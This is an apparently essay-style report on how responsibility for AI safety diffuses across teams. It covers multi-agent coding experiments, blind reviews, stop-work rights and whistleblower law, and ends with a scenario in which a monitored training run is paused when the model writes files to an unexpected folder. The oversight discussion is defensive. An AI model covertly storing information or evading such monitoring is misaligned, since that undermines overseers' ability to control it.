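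The measures that failed may be more useful to a manager. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system also failed, as did requiring agents to pass their concerns to the project manager. If people behaved the same way, telling all of a company's engineers that "safety is everyone's job" would achieve very little.

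The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker than it looks in the table. Another AI model, which knew how each run had turned out, judged whether the agents had tested the system and noticed harm. In a second task, building a news recommender, the lead and document together were again the most reliable arrangement, but testing, discovering and fixing consistently explained part of the teams' shortfall with only one of the five models. The experiments also used only Claude models.

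A safety lead might work less well among people, partly because the lead agent's authority came from an instruction that the other agents had no reason to resist. A human lead has a boss, a career and colleagues with deadlines, and the specialists in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found that a title can carry little authority. The agents were also copies of one model, so the lead could understand the others' code about as well as they did, which few human specialists can do.

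Most importantly, each team existed for a single run. Over several months, people might learn to leave safety to the lead, as bank managers may have done once their bank appointed a chief risk officer. The experiment would not have shown this even among agents, because Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether *any* agent tested the system. If the lead kept testing, that measure could have missed that the other seven coding agents had stopped looking. Group chat and mutual review might also work better among people who know one another and can tell when a colleague is worried.

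### Checking without seeing the first verdict

Second reviewers have one less reason to relax their search if they don't see the first reviewer's verdict. The inspection experiments described earlier give some support for this, but the hospital study shows how hard it is to arrange independent reviews.

Nishi and colleagues propose a version for conferences. An author who resubmits a paper would have to disclose any earlier ethics flags in confidence. The new conference could then ask an ethics reviewer to assess the concern without showing the other reviewers the earlier review, its scores or where it came from. The author would remain answerable for the problem, and the new conference could reach its own conclusion. Nobody has tried this yet, and authors could keep quiet about an earlier flag unless the conferences share records.

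OpenAI's guidelines include something resembling an independent check. Bu reports that a second staff member writes a "dissent report" after looking for flaws in the safety case and separately estimating the risk. The training team must respond. Then a group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Someone assigned to disagree has a good reason to search hard for flaws. But the dissenter starts from the team's own safety case and could easily overlook whatever it leaves out. Each leader may also assume that another would have vetoed the run if something were seriously wrong.

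Hiding the first reviewer's verdict keeps the second reviewer alert, but the engineer will still hear that both approved. The approval should therefore also state what nobody examined. An experiment on false news suggests why. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed people true and false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning from fact-checkers, people found the false ones without a warning slightly more believable, as if the fact-checkers had cleared them. The effect disappeared when some of the true headlines carried a label saying they had been verified, because people could then see that nobody had checked the unlabelled ones.

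A committee's conditions may mislead a researcher in the same way. The committee could list the parts of the project it did not examine, which would take perhaps an hour. Institutions may still dislike such a list, because after an accident it would show that they knew what they had not examined. They might also protect themselves by adding the same long list of exclusions to every approval, and researchers would soon stop reading it. The list will help only if it is short and specific to the project.

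A blind second review takes far more work because another expert has to repeat the first review. The second reviewer may also waste time on questions the first has already settled. It makes sense to save blind second reviews for projects that could do serious harm, and to let the reviewers discuss their findings once both have written down their conclusions.

### Stopping work and speaking up

None of these arrangements helps much when an engineer notices a danger but cannot act on it. Stop-work schemes, which are common in construction and the oil industry, let anyone halt a job that looks unsafe.

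Such authority works only if people recognise the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to stop any job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test gave abnormal readings, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and continued. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died.

People also need to be able to stop work without being penalized. Suppose a one-day pause in a training run costs a company $200,000 and the harm it might prevent would cost $50 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 0.4% (200,000 ÷ 50,000,000). If engineers paused whenever the chance was 1%, about 99 in every 100 pauses would be unnecessary, but the company would still save money on average. An engineer whose manager counts those 99 against her will wait until she is much surer. Companies therefore have to treat false alarms as a normal expense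 and leave time for them in the schedule.

Research finds that many employees keep concerns to themselves. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Some feared being seen as troublemakers, and others thought speaking up would make no difference. Legal protection can reduce the fear of punishment, but only managers who act on warnings can persuade people that warnings are worth giving.

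Managers also need to expect more bad news when a scheme works. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found higher recorded rates of medication errors where nurses considered their managers more open, probably because those nurses were more willing to report mistakes. A manager who responds to such a rise by demanding fewer reports could undo the improvement.

At OpenAI, executives overruled two employees who had warned about monitoring. More recently, in October 2026, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One of them had co-led the company's work on safety cases. They wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the company allowed. They acknowledge that other accounts are circulating, and they have an interest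 in having theirs believed. But even employees who think the company was right may hesitate to raise a concern if they cannot tell why the three were dismissed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI companies from retaliating against covered employees who report that the company's activities pose a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. The protection applies to reports made to the authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. METR notes that the safety commitments these companies publish are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who reports that her company has ignored those commitments is therefore reporting a breach of the law.

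The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who just runs a test. They must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is catastrophic. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that laws cover any danger to public health and safety, as New York's general whistleblower law does, and rates SB 53's wording as a lower standard. An odd folder would not meet either standard. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They would not have to show that the company had broken any law, which LawAI, a legal research institute, considers most important.

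*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives governments ways to check the companies' claims. These checks depend partly on employees who are willing to talk.

Britain has no comparable law. In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left because of safety concerns. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements and recommended ways to close each one. The gaps include weak protection for whistleblowers, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few controls on training and on models that companies use internally. The committee also suggested giving AI developers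 a legal duty to prevent harm.

A government can halt a release only much later than an engineer can stop a run, and only if ministers know that something is wrong. Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that they will find out. A duty on the company might give its directors a reason to listen to their engineers, but it would not by itself make anyone on the night shift feel responsible for dealing with an odd message.

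### One training run

Suppose the engineer with the odd folder works for a company that combines all five designs. She is preparing a three-week reinforcement learning run to train a coding agent. On the first day of planning, she learns that a randomly chosen person from another team will question her about how she judged the risks.

She starts with a blank page and writes down everything she thinks could go wrong. She opens the company's list of common hazards only after she finishes, and it reminds her of two more, for a total of eight. A reviewer who receives the technical plan but not her list finds six hazards, four of which she had also found. Together they have found ten.

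The overlap between their lists can be used to estimate roughly how many hazards they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The reviewer found four of the engineer's eight hazards, which suggests that he catches about half of them. If the six he found are half of the total, there are about twelve. Together they found ten, so about two remain undiscovered. The method works only if he hasn't seen her list, and even then the estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things. The approval includes the estimate, so she knows to expect at least two hazards that nobody has thought of, which gives her a better reason to stay alert than a general reminder about safety would.

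The questioner then asks how she would know if the model were storing information somewhere it shouldn't. She realises that she wouldn't, because her logs record network traffic but not what the model writes to disk. She adds a log of file changes. The approval that she receives two days later includes this table:

| Part of the run | Examined before approval? | Who watches it during the run |
|---|---|---|
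| Network isolation | Yes, by the reviewer | Monitoring software and the security team |
| Scoring of the model's answers | Yes, by the engineer and the reviewer | The engineer |
| 300 tasks added last week | No | The engineer, who reads a sample each day |
| Files the model writes | No | The engineer, or her deputy at night |

The engineer is responsible for watching her parts of the run and reporting what she sees. The research director is responsible for giving her enough time to do it, and for any decision to continue against her advice. The reviewer is responsible for the parts he examined. If something goes wrong with the network isolation, the company cannot blame the engineer merely because the run is in her name.

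On the ninth day of a run, an engineer sees in the file log that the model is writing to a folder it has no reason to use. Anyone working on the run may pause it for 24 hours without permission, so she pauses it. The schedule includes three spare days for such pauses. The director can restart the run early only by giving a written reason, and the engineer can take any disagreement to a safety officer who does not report to the director.

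She spends the day tracing the files, which turn out to be temporary copies that a badly written tool failed to delete. The company has lost a day of training but now has a repaired tool, and the director thanks her at the next team meeting. Even if she treated that as moral credit, she would still be responsible for investigating the next unexplained file.

Apart from the lost day, the process has taken about a week of skilled people's time. That is too much to spend on every small experiment, but worth spending on a run that could do serious damage.

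The company also keeps both lists of hazards. On this run, the engineer found eight of the ten known hazards before any reviewer helped her. If engineers find only half of the known hazards over the next dozen similar runs, while reviewers working from the plans alone find as many as before, the engineers have probably begun to leave the search to the reviewers.
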